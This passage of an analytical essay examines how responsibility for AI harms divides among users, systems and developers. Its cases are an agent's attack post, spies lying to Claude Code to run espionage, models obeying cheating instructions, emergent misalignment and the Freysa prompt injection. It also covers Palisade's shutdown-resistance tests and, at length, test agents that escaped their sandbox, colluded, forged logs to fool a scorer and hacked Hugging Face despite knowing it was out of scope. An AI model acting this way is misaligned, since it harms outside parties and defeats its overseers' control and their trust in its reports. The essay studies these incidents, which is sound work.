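If the user's account is true, a faithful proxy would probably not have attacked Shambaugh, because the user wanted code contributions and had told the agent in general terms not to be nasty. But the user had also told the agent to respond as it liked, and left it running for six days after the post appeared. We might expect someone who would never have accepted the attack to have stopped the agent sooner. Shambaugh believed the agent had probably written the post on its own, and suspected the user had been too interested in the experiment to end it.

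How the agent would have acted for a well-meaning user depends on whether we count its personality file as part of the system or as part of the user's instructions. If the file is part of the system, the agent would probably have written a similar post for any user who gave it the same tasks. If it is part of the instructions, we have to ask how the agent would have behaved with a milder file. Before the user came forward, Shambaugh conjectured that the standard file supplied with OpenClaw, the software the agent ran on, could have been enough to produce the post. That file includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, and an agent could follow them by answering a rejection with an indignant post. The agent could also edit its own file, so either it or the user could have written any given line.

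Shambaugh argued that it matters little whether a malicious person directed the agent or it rewrote its own goals under poor supervision. In the first case anyone can harass people easily and without being traced, and in the second the software attacks people who get in its way. A commenter on his site replied that it matters a great deal, because blurring the distinction lets people pass off intentional behaviour as an innocent error. Shambaugh is right about the system, because on either explanation it published a personal attack on someone who had turned down its code, and that behaviour needs correcting. The commenter is right about the user, who was malicious if they directed the attack and reckless if the agent rewrote its own goals.

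### A system deceived about its purpose

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which the users had lied to the system. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The attackers told the system that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was testing defences. They also divided the work into tasks that each looked innocent. The attackers chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, while the system did 80–90% of the work.

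The comparisons put the campaign in the first row of the table, as misuse, even though the system did most of the work. A faithful proxy would have carried out the espionage for these users without being lied to. The same work would have been a useful service to a well-meaning user, such as a security tester with the target's permission.

The attackers presumably lied to Claude Code because they expected it to refuse an honest request, so its training was an obstacle to them, though not for long. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, so the campaign as a whole showed signs of an attack that the separate tasks did not. A system that could connect the tasks might have stopped earlier. Under DeepMind's definitions, Claude Code's compliance was also misalignment if it had enough information to recognise the harm.

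This account comes from the developer, Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its system as deceived rather than willing. But Anthropic also disclosed less flattering details, such as Claude's tendency to overstate its findings. Claude sometimes told the attackers that it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and this unreliability helped protect the targets. Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts and improved its tools for detecting such campaigns.

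### Leaving the wrong unsaid

The spies knew what they wanted and hid it from the system. People can also avoid spelling out a wrong they are happy to profit from. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether handing a task to a machine makes this easier, using 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants.

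Most of the studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants privately see the result of a die roll and report it, and the reported number sets their pay, from one US cent for a one to six cents for a six. Nobody has to lie, but lying pays. In the first main study, 597 people each had ten rolls to report, and the researchers assigned them at random to one of four methods:

- Some reported the rolls themselves, and about 95% were honest.
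- Some wrote a rule for a machine, saying what it should report for each of the six results. About 75% were honest.
- Some chose one of three sets of example data to train a machine. The examples were honest, sometimes dishonest or always dishonest. About 50% chose honesty.
- Some set a machine a goal by turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only about 15% were honest.

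In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use a machine or report for themselves. About half used the machine, whichever method was offered, and their honesty followed the same pattern. Across the two studies, between 12% and 16% of people who set a goal were honest.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by arguing that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" cannot avoid knowing that this is a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention lying, because the machine chooses the method.

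A faithful proxy would have had to ask the people who turned the dial whether they wanted false reports, and that question would have removed the ambiguity that made cheating comfortable. The rule-writing group gives a rough idea of how many would have said yes, though writing a rule is not quite the same as answering a direct question. About 25% of that group were willing to spell out a lie, while about 85% of those who used the dial cheated. For roughly 60 in every 100 participants, the cheating seems to have depended on not having to specify it. These people belong in the bottom row of the table, because they would not have ordered the cheating and the machine would not have cheated for a user who set it to accuracy.

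The open-ended hack could be a case of this kind. If Brown was vague because he did not want to know how the system would get the money, he contributed more than careless wording. His request would not show this, because a user who had not thought about the method could have typed the same thing.

The result does not carry over directly to people who type requests to an AI agent, because the dial was not a language model. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about 25% asked for at least some cheating, by their own classification. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, still far below the figure for the dial. Participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from people in the die-roll task, and only slightly more in a second task, in which they had to declare income for tax. The dial is closer to software that a business sets to maximise revenue.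 Köbis and colleagues cite a ride-sharing algorithm, set to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and trigger higher prices.

The researchers also paid 975 people to act as agents and follow the written instructions, and they gave the same instructions to language models. Both nearly always carried out honest instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that GPT-4 obeyed 93% of the instructions to cheat fully in the die-roll task, while human agents obeyed 42%. In the tax task, the figures were 61% and 26%. Three other models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also mostly obeyed.

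Developers released these models in 2023 and 2024 and have replaced them several times since, so the figures are weak evidence of how current agents would respond. They do show how each party can contribute. When the user openly asked for cheating, a human agent could have stopped it by refusing, but the models usually did not refuse. Köbis and colleagues tried to change this by adding reminders about honesty. A general statement about fairness and integrity helped somewhat. The most effective reminder flatly prohibited misreporting the die roll and came at the end of the user's message. A developer can hardly write such a prohibition for every possible task, so the researchers did not find this result encouraging.

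### Retraining with wider effects than the user intended

Some users can change the system itself, because developers often let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws in answer to requests that did not ask for flaws. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models also began to give malicious advice, act deceptively and express misaligned preferences on subjects unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this unexpected result emergent misalignment.

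They published the work in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper, the fine-tuned version of GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, the fine-tuned model answered that AI should enslave humanity.

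A customer might fine-tune a model in this way to slip flaws into other people's software. This is misuse, because the customer wants the flaws. But the customer does not want the model to recommend violence to whoever talks to it next. A faithful proxy would therefore never have acquired that habit, which clearly answers the first of the two questions for this wider harm.

The second question is less straightforward, because retraining changes which system we are asking about. The original system did not give harmful advice to well-meaning users, but the fine-tuned system does, so it looks simply misaligned. To see what the customer contributed, we should ask whether the original system would have turned out this way if a well-meaning person had retrained it. The researchers' control experiments come close to answering this. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned,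 and neither did models trained on insecure code with requests that gave an innocent reason for it, such as teaching. The wider harm therefore seems to have needed both the bad examples and a model that generalised from them. However, a well-meaning customer could produce the same effect by accident, for instance by training on badly written code without noticing the flaws.

How much of the effect to attribute to the model depends on what causes it, which researchers still dispute. In Nature Asia's summary, Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour, which then appears in other tasks. On this explanation, the customer has taught the model a general behaviour through a narrow example. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes the developer's safety training. In that case, the bad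 behaviour was already latent in the system, and the customer removed what was suppressing it.

There is some evidence that the original model helps determine where misalignment appears after narrow fine-tuning, although without the fine-tuning it might not appear at all. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

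Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as holding across model families, model sizes and fine-tuning methods. It also cites findings that the measured size of the effect changes substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual tests do not distinguish misaligned models from models that have only become less capable. It proposes comparing each fine-tuned model with its original, and with a counterpart trained on harmless data, across eight kinds of bad behaviour.

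Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little retraining quickly makes misaligned models behave well again. Most of that recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. The effect is therefore real, but its size in any one experiment may depend a good deal on how the researchers built the data. A developer investigating a customer's misbehaving model should not assume that the 20% figure applies, or that a little retraining will fix the model.

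### Instructions from an outsider

In prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions that can lead the system to cause harm that neither it nor the user intended. OpenAI's Operator still followed some planted instructions after the company had added mitigations.

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) describes a public contest in November 2024 in which players paid a rising fee for each message they sent to persuade an agent called Freysa to hand over its prize fund. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one of them misled the agent about the purpose of the function it used to approve transfers, and it released about $47,000. The organisers had invited people to try, so this was not theft. The player also wrote to the agent openly, whereas an attacker would normally hide the instruction in something the agent reads while working. But the weakness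 is the same in both cases, since the agent let someone with no authority over the money redefine its task.

In an ordinary attack of this kind, the user never wanted the harm, so a faithful proxy would not have done it. The system did it for a well-meaning user. These answers put the attack in the second row of the table, alongside the power-seeking hack. That is a poor fit, because the agent may have had no bad aims and the harm would not have happened without the attacker.

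Both questions assume two parties, but this case has three. We can fix the questions by putting the attacker in the user's place. A faithful proxy for the attacker would have sent the attacker the money, so the attacker misused the system, even though it belonged to somebody else. The system was still at fault, because it followed someone who was not its principal. Training a system to obey instructions more exactly will not correct this fault unless the training also covers whose instructions to obey.

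### How much each party contributed

The two questions have only yes-or-no answers, but real systems behave differently from one occasion to the next. The invented figures below therefore show how often a harm might occur with each pairing of user and system.

When an AI agent fills in insurance claims, one possible harm is that a false claim reaches the insurer. Honest users want to claim only what they lost, while dishonest users want to claim more. A sound agent questions any loss that lacks evidence, but a faulty one adds plausible losses of its own because they bring the user more money.

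| Chance of a false claim | Sound system | Faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 1% | 9% |
| Dishonest user | 5% | 61% |

The sound system catches most attempts to cheat, and honest users strike out most of the invented losses. When a dishonest user meets the faulty system, neither corrects the other, and the chance jumps to 61%. (The sound system is not a faithful proxy, which would file whatever claim a dishonest user wanted.)

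When a dishonest user has a faulty system, the chance of harm is 61%, 60 percentage points higher than with an honest user and a sound system. Repairing the system would lower the chance to 5%, a drop of 56 points. Replacing the dishonest user with an honest one would lower it to 9%, a drop of 52 points. The two drops add up to 108 points, although the dishonest user and faulty system together add only 60.

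Both figures are correct. A dishonest user adds 4 points when the system is sound, and a faulty system adds 8 when the user is honest. The other 48 arise only when the user is dishonest and the system is faulty, so either remedy removes them, and adding the effects of the two remedies counts them twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result among the parties without counting anything twice. It introduces the parties one at a time in every possible order and averages what each of them adds:

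- If the dishonest user comes first, the user adds 4 points (from 1% to 5%) and the faulty system then adds 56 (from 5% to 61%).
- If the faulty system comes first, it adds 8 points (from 1% to 9%) and the dishonest user then adds 52 (from 9% to 61%).

The user's share is the average of 4 and 52, which is 28 points, and the system's is the average of 8 and 56, which is 32. The two shares add up to 60.

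With two parties, this method always splits the joint part in half, so here each party gets its own points plus 24 of the 48. Treating the parties alike is a reasonable rule, but the four percentages do not require it. We could instead divide the 48 points in proportion to what each party adds alone, which would give the user a total of 20 points and the system 40. Someone who thinks users must accept a system with whatever flaws it has could assign all 48 to the user, giving the user 52 points and the system 8. All of these divisions are consistent with the same facts, so any exact split between the user and the system is partly a convention.

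The size of the joint part depends on how we measure it. A dishonest user multiplies the risk by five and a faulty system multiplies it by nine. If these effects simply multiplied together, a dishonest user with a faulty system would produce false claims 45% of the time, so on that scale only 16 of the 61 percentage points need a special explanation. Percentage points are the better measure for anyone counting false claims, because each point is one more false claim in every hundred.

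A developer or insurer deciding what to do needs to know how much each remedy would remove, which the shares of 32 and 28 don't measure. That amount changes once the other remedy is in place. After the system has been repaired, replacing the dishonest user removes only 4 more points.

It also needs to know how common each pairing is. Suppose one user in a hundred is dishonest and everyone uses the faulty system. About 9.5% of all claims are then false. Repairing the system would cut this to about 1%, while making every user honest would cut it only to 9%, because nearly all the false claims come from honest users who failed to notice what the system had added.

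## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what the evidence can show

Few incidents leave the evidence we need to say what a faithful proxy would have done, or how the same system would have behaved for somebody else. An attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left a good deal of that evidence. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI and outside researchers have published reports based on the agents' records.

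The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known security flaw to exploit. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk hacking, to measure their full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Some of them also practised forging the records of their own actions, mainly to hide their cheating from an automated scorer.

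OpenAI had trained the models, ran the test environment and set the tasks, so it was developer, operator and user at once. Much of the difficulty in the bank case comes from Brown and the developer wanting different things, but here the attack could be attributed only to the company or the system. It was misuse only if somebody at OpenAI directed the agents to a harmful end, and neither OpenAI nor the outside researchers reported any instruction to attack Hugging Face.

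### Three readings of the attack

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said that the model "was doing what it was asked". On this reading, the attack was a specification failure. OpenAI had told systems that are good at hacking to pass a hacking test, with fewer restraints than usual, and had not thought through what they might do to pass. OpenAI's first disclosure gave this reading some support, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Justin Cappos similarly says in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless someone explicitly trains them not to. If he is right, the fault lies in the training rather than the wording of the request.

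Other commentators replied that the agents had broken their instructions. OpenAI had not published its prompts, so they relied on ExploitGym's public ones, which name the server to attack and the flaw to use, and rule out success by unrelated techniques. They argued that attacking another company could hardly be part of such a task. They thought it more likely that the models were trying to get a high score by whatever route they could find, which they called misalignment. Similarly, Micah Carroll, an OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, presented the attack as proof that misalignment would be a key concern from now on.

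A third group attributed the attack to the company. The Cloud Security Alliance wrote that the "attacker" was OpenAI, which had deliberately turned the classifiers off. *When guardrails go wrong* also attributed it to the users of a closed model, who "unintentionally launched a significant cyberattack". Higgins, writing about OpenAI's later disclosures, argued that the company could simply have told its agents not to hack, and that its failure to do so suggests it wanted to see whether they would.

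Some people also repeated the sceptics' argument that AI agents have no agency of their own. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* answers that OpenAI can be responsible for its models even though they are not fully under its control. That seems right, so evidence that OpenAI was negligent does not count against misalignment, and the real disagreement over the system is between the first two readings. Four questions help to decide it:

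- What did the user tell the system?
- What did the system take itself to be permitted to do?
- Does the behaviour persist once the instruction is clear?
- How does it vary with the setting, such as the difficulty of the task or the safeguards in place?

If the attack was a specification failure, we should expect vague or conflicting instructions, agents that believed they had permission, and behaviour that stops when the instructions improve. If it was misalignment, we should expect agents that recognised the limits and crossed them.

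### What the agents were told, and what they thought was allowed

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and an outside team published separate reports. Three researchers wrote the outside report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' step-by-step written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found and used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

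According to METR, agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. This largely confirms what Stamos's critics had inferred from the public prompts. It also means that Higgins's complaint about the later incidents, that nobody had ruled out hacking, does not easily apply to this one.

A warning about scoring is not permission to attack, even if, as a defender of Stamos could say, it is not a ban either. Hardly any student told that copied answers will get no marks would think they were allowed to break into the examiner's office. METR saw no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that what they or others were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was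 out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few held back, including one that judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and another that kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines.

The agents' actions are better evidence than what they wrote about the rule. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the passing answer to any task without solving it. But they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any answer they had not obtained through the specified flaw, so they did not rely on this method. As METR understands it, OpenAI had built no such check, so they could have submitted these answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for a way around the rule, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. An agent that had merely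 misread a vague request would have had no reason to do any of this.

OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they wanted solutions to the test, while METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR used an AI model to label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate, so the figures are only weak evidence for its conclusion.

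The difference matters because an agent that steals a solution may still be trying to do what its user asked, though by forbidden means. An agent that sets out to fool the scorer is pursuing the score instead of the task. METR's version fits agents that were already confident their tasks had no solution, but neither version fits Stamos's reading well. OpenAI wanted to know how good its models were at exploiting flaws, and it would not have learned this from a stolen answer or a deceived scorer.

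METR also found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack once it was under way, though some took only a brief part. This makes it very hard to blame the attack on a few unusual runs. The figure doesn't show that 90% of all agents would attack a company if they had the chance, because METR counted only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours. All of these agents were already using a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never appeared on the board.

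### Instructions from other agents

Agents that reached the board received requests and assignments from other agents as well as instructions from OpenAI, and METR thinks they may have treated these messages as instructions too. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments. Another, which had earlier written "We should obey collective," seems to have agreed under pressure from other agents to an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task. An agent considering emailing the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access. METR searched for agents that considered alerting a human and found only three to six, none of which did so. Some agents reported their concerns to the board instead.

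This makes it less clear whom the agents took to be their principal. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes that the habit spread to improvised channels. An agent that obeyed the board may have been doing roughly what it had learned to do, but for parties with no authority over it. That resembles prompt injection, except that there was no outside attacker. The senders were mostly copies of the same model taking the same test.

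In this incident, "the system" could mean one agent, the 700 that took part, or the research model, which ran about 95% of the agents involved. An agent that joined late did not choose the target or find the way in, so it may seem less to blame when judged alone. The model is the better unit for deciding whether there was misalignment, because copies of it founded the board, planned the attack and took part in it. The developer would also have to correct the model, since retraining one copy would not be useful.

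### What OpenAI had set up and rewarded

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario". It therefore rejects the first reading, though much of its evidence concerns conditions OpenAI itself created.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it let them work, and an agent with an impossible task has no natural stopping point. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and its models rarely gave up on a task.

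An impossible assignment might also tempt a person to cheat, so this pressure helps to explain the attack, but the attack was still not obedience. A good employee would report that the job could not be done, and that report would have been useful to OpenAI, which wanted to know what its models could do.

The more damaging evidence against OpenAI is about training. When it looked back through the records, it found that it had rewarded similar behaviour:

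- One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a weakness in the set-up to get at the original, copied it and received a positive reward.
- Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself privileges that it was not supposed to have, changed the time and was rewarded for it.

OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. OpenAI adds that the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is hard to draw in training, because developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find a hidden shortcut.

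These findings suggest that the first reading was right about there being a specification failure but wrong about where it occurred. The prompt told the agents to stay within the rules, but the model had learned in training that breaking them could be rewarded. The resulting system had a tendency its developer did not want, which is misalignment, and a badly specified reward probably helped to cause it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues used the word "accident" in this sense ten years earlier. It is less certain that the rewards caused the attack, because a resemblance between what was rewarded in training and what happened later is only suggestive. The evidence would be stronger if researchers removed the examples that rewarded rule-breaking, trained the model again and found that the tendency had gone.

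OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised against stopping the test because they saw no need. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of that service. It took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack began four days later, and OpenAI did not link it to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. OpenAI thinks that if its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

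In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, the engineer Daniel Alabi criticises OpenAI for assessing the model's intent only once, at the start of the test, even though a long-running task can create new risks as the agent gains new capabilities. The later reports support this criticism. The agents on the board spent the first evening mostly asking one another questions, and the attack began more than two days later. Assessing a single agent at the start would not have revealed a plan to attack Hugging Face, because no such plan existed yet. OpenAI's failure to watch what followed is good evidence of carelessness, whatever its legal significance, but it was not an instruction to the agents.

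### When a clearer instruction stops the behaviour

Researchers had already argued about how to tell whether a system had disobeyed or its instructions were unclear. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they went on to the next one. Some models disabled the shutdown so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs when it was told to allow itself to be shut down, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction.

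Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions had caused the behavior. The model had one instruction to complete the problems and another to allow the shutdown, and it had not been told which took priority. In its reasoning, they found a concern with finishing the task and little sign of a wish to survive. They then told the model explicitly to accept the shutdown even if its work was unfinished. With this change, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, complied every time.

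Palisade later tested more than a dozen models, including with clearer instructions. Clearer wording reduced resistance to shutdown, but some models, notably xAI's Grok 4, still interfered, and in some set-ups a model did so in up to 97% of runs. Models were also less likely to obey an instruction to allow the shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers and operators put standing instructions that are supposed to carry more weight. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain most of what o3 did in the original experiment, but not what every other model did. The same action can be a specification failure in one model and misalignment in another, and researchers can find out which by rewriting the instruction and rerunning the test.

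The closest thing to this test in the Hugging Face case is an experiment that OpenAI ran after the attack. It measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, first with the sparse, general prompts OpenAI uses to test research models, and then with the software and system prompt that its customers' agents run with. With the second set-up, which includes instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold.

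Even if a few standing instructions prevent nearly all such behaviour, this supports Stamos less than it might seem to, because the agents in the Hugging Face case didn't just need to be told. They wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on. In Palisade's first experiment, by contrast, the instructions left a real conflict, and a sensible reader could have been unsure which to follow. A reminder that changes the behaviour of an agent like those in the Hugging Face case makes it give more weight to a limit it already knew about, rather than removing an ambiguity.

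In the experiment, OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to clearer instructions. OpenAI called the results preliminary and did not say which model it had tested. The tested model may not have been the research model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI shut that one down in July.

The chance of another such attack also need not fall a hundredfold just because the rate per agent does. One agent founded the message board that the attackers used, and hundreds of others joined once they found it. If founders became a hundred times rarer but a company ran a hundred times as many agents, it could expect about as many boards as before. But if agents that came across a board were also a hundred times less willing to join in, an attack on this scale might never happen.

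Comparisons with other developers' models would also help to show whether the behavior came from the model or its setting. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, at rates between 8% and 14%. Cheating on such tests is therefore not unique to OpenAI's research model, although trying to cheat is much less serious than breaking into another company.

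### What an investigator would need

In July 2026, before its own investigation began, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents of this kind and have the worst ones investigated in depth, preferably by independent researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. In a May 2026 report, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it did not regard the Hugging Face incident as isolated.

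METR divided the work into two parts. The first is to establish what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they tried to deceive people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is to find the cause, for instance by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it. For this, investigators need to run the models themselves, recreate similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough work, METR would like to remove parts of the training data and see what changes.

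The investigation that followed covered much of the first part and little of the second. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, including what the agents were told, what they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether the test contributed. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern and whether the agents would have gone further. METR also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and said its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the outside team from running the most informative experiment, which was to give the same model a clearer instruction and see what it did.

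So METR could give good evidence about what the agents were told and what they took to be permitted. Almost all the evidence about whether the behaviour persists and how it varies with the setting comes from OpenAI. The company disclosed much that reflects badly on it, such as the rewards and the missed alert, but it also has an interest in finding that the attack was an outlier and that its customers' version of the system is much safer. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check the claims in it.

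*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, an online post, lists experiments that someone with full access could run. One is to tell the model that OpenAI's researchers will watch its progress closely. If it then misbehaves less, this is evidence that it knows its behaviour is unwanted. Another is to put the model in charge of beds at a simulated hospital, with an occupancy target, to see how far it will go to report success. A third is to train the model further to believe that hacking an outside company would lead to an investigation and possibly the model's deletion, then check whether it would still hack one. The post also suggests tests in which the behaviour the grader rewards differs from the behaviour that would get the model released, to find out which the model pursues.

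The first of these would need a control, because a notice that researchers are watching may also remind the model of the rules, and that could reduce misbehaviour in a model that had lost sight of them. A better test would compare three groups of runs: one with the usual prompt, one with a plain reminder to stay within the test, and one with both the reminder and the notice. If misbehaviour fell only in the group with the notice, that would suggest the model knew the rule and was avoiding detection.

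### What logs and stated reasoning cannot settle

Logs are good evidence of what agents did, though the Hugging Face logs are incomplete. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained forged entries. The forgeries METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it may have missed more convincing ones. The transcripts covered only agents that had used the board, so they show why agents joined but not how those agents differed from the thousands that never found the board, or that found something like it and did not use it.

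Most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that these reading agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by the reading agents but could not rule them out. The bias it did notice would make the attacking agents look better than they were, so its findings may understate what they knew.

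Even reading every line by hand would not settle whether the agents' written reasons caused their decisions. When an agent writes that its task is impossible and its peers are attacking, that may be why it acted, or it may be a plausible sentence accompanying a decision with other causes. The Hugging Face transcripts contain many such reasons, which differ from agent to agent, while the agents' conduct was much more uniform. The model's training may have made joining likely, with each agent then finding its own words for it. The agents may instead have weighed different reasons and mostly reached the same conclusion.

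The written reasoning is more useful for showing what an agent had taken into account. An agent that writes that the user authorised only the target server has at least represented the limit, whatever then drove its behaviour. This is enough to count against a misunderstanding, and roughly enough to show that the agent caused harm knowingly, as DeepMind's definition of misalignment requires. It does not show that the agent understood why the limit mattered, which someone would need to know before blaming it. The absence of such a sentence does not show ignorance, since an agent need not write down everything it could have worked out.

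Transcripts of the attack cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had acted differently. If OpenAI had removed the 198 unsolved tasks, or stopped the test after the alert on 27 June, the July attack would probably not have happened, but the model would still have had the tendencies it acquired in training. The logs would then have contained nothing to investigate, and OpenAI might have learned of the fault only when an agent with some other impossible task sought help.

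## How people and the law divide responsibility

Jurors, journalists and customers usually judge who caused an AI incident from a short account of what happened, without reading the transcripts. Carro and Lagnado used the bank hack to study how people make these judgments. They ran five online studies with participants in the UK and the US, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Each participant read one version of the story and rated every party in it from 0 to 100 on several scales, including how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee the losses. The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so a participant could give both Brown and the system 100 for causing the same theft.

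### Who people think caused the theft

The table shows the average causal ratings from the second and fourth studies. The fourth added the developer to two versions of the story.

| Version | User | System | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed hack | 82 | 62 | not in the story |
| Open-ended hack | 51 | 80 | not in the story |
| Power-seeking hack | 48 | 78 | not in the story |
| Instructed hack, developer ignored its own test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
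| Open-ended hack, developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Participants saw Brown as the main cause when he dictated both the goal and the means. They saw the system as the main cause when it chose the means, and whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. Blame followed the same pattern, averaging 87 for Brown and 47 for the system in the instructed hack, and 50 for Brown and 74 for the system in the open-ended one.

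So people's judgments depended much more on who chose the means than on who chose the end, which supports the comparison with an employee who robs a bank after a vague request for money. But participants divided responsibility for the theft between Brown and the system, whereas the attribution view would assign it to one party. They gave the system 62 for a theft that Brown had ordered, and they gave Brown 48 for the power-seeking hack, although he had only talked about his campaign.

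The result for the instructed hack differs from earlier findings on one person ordering another to do harm, where people usually rated the person who carried out the order as the greater cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an obedient AI system has little freedom to refuse, so they focus on whoever gave the order.

The third study tested this by reversing the roles, so that a rogue AI system gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the system told him to break into the bank, participants rated Brown 84 and the system 56. When it told him only to make money quickly, they rated him 93 and the system 27. People apparently expect more of a human in either role. A human who chose to rob a bank scored higher than an AI system that made the same choice (93 against 80), and a human who gave a vague instruction scored higher than an AI system that gave the same one (51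 against 27).

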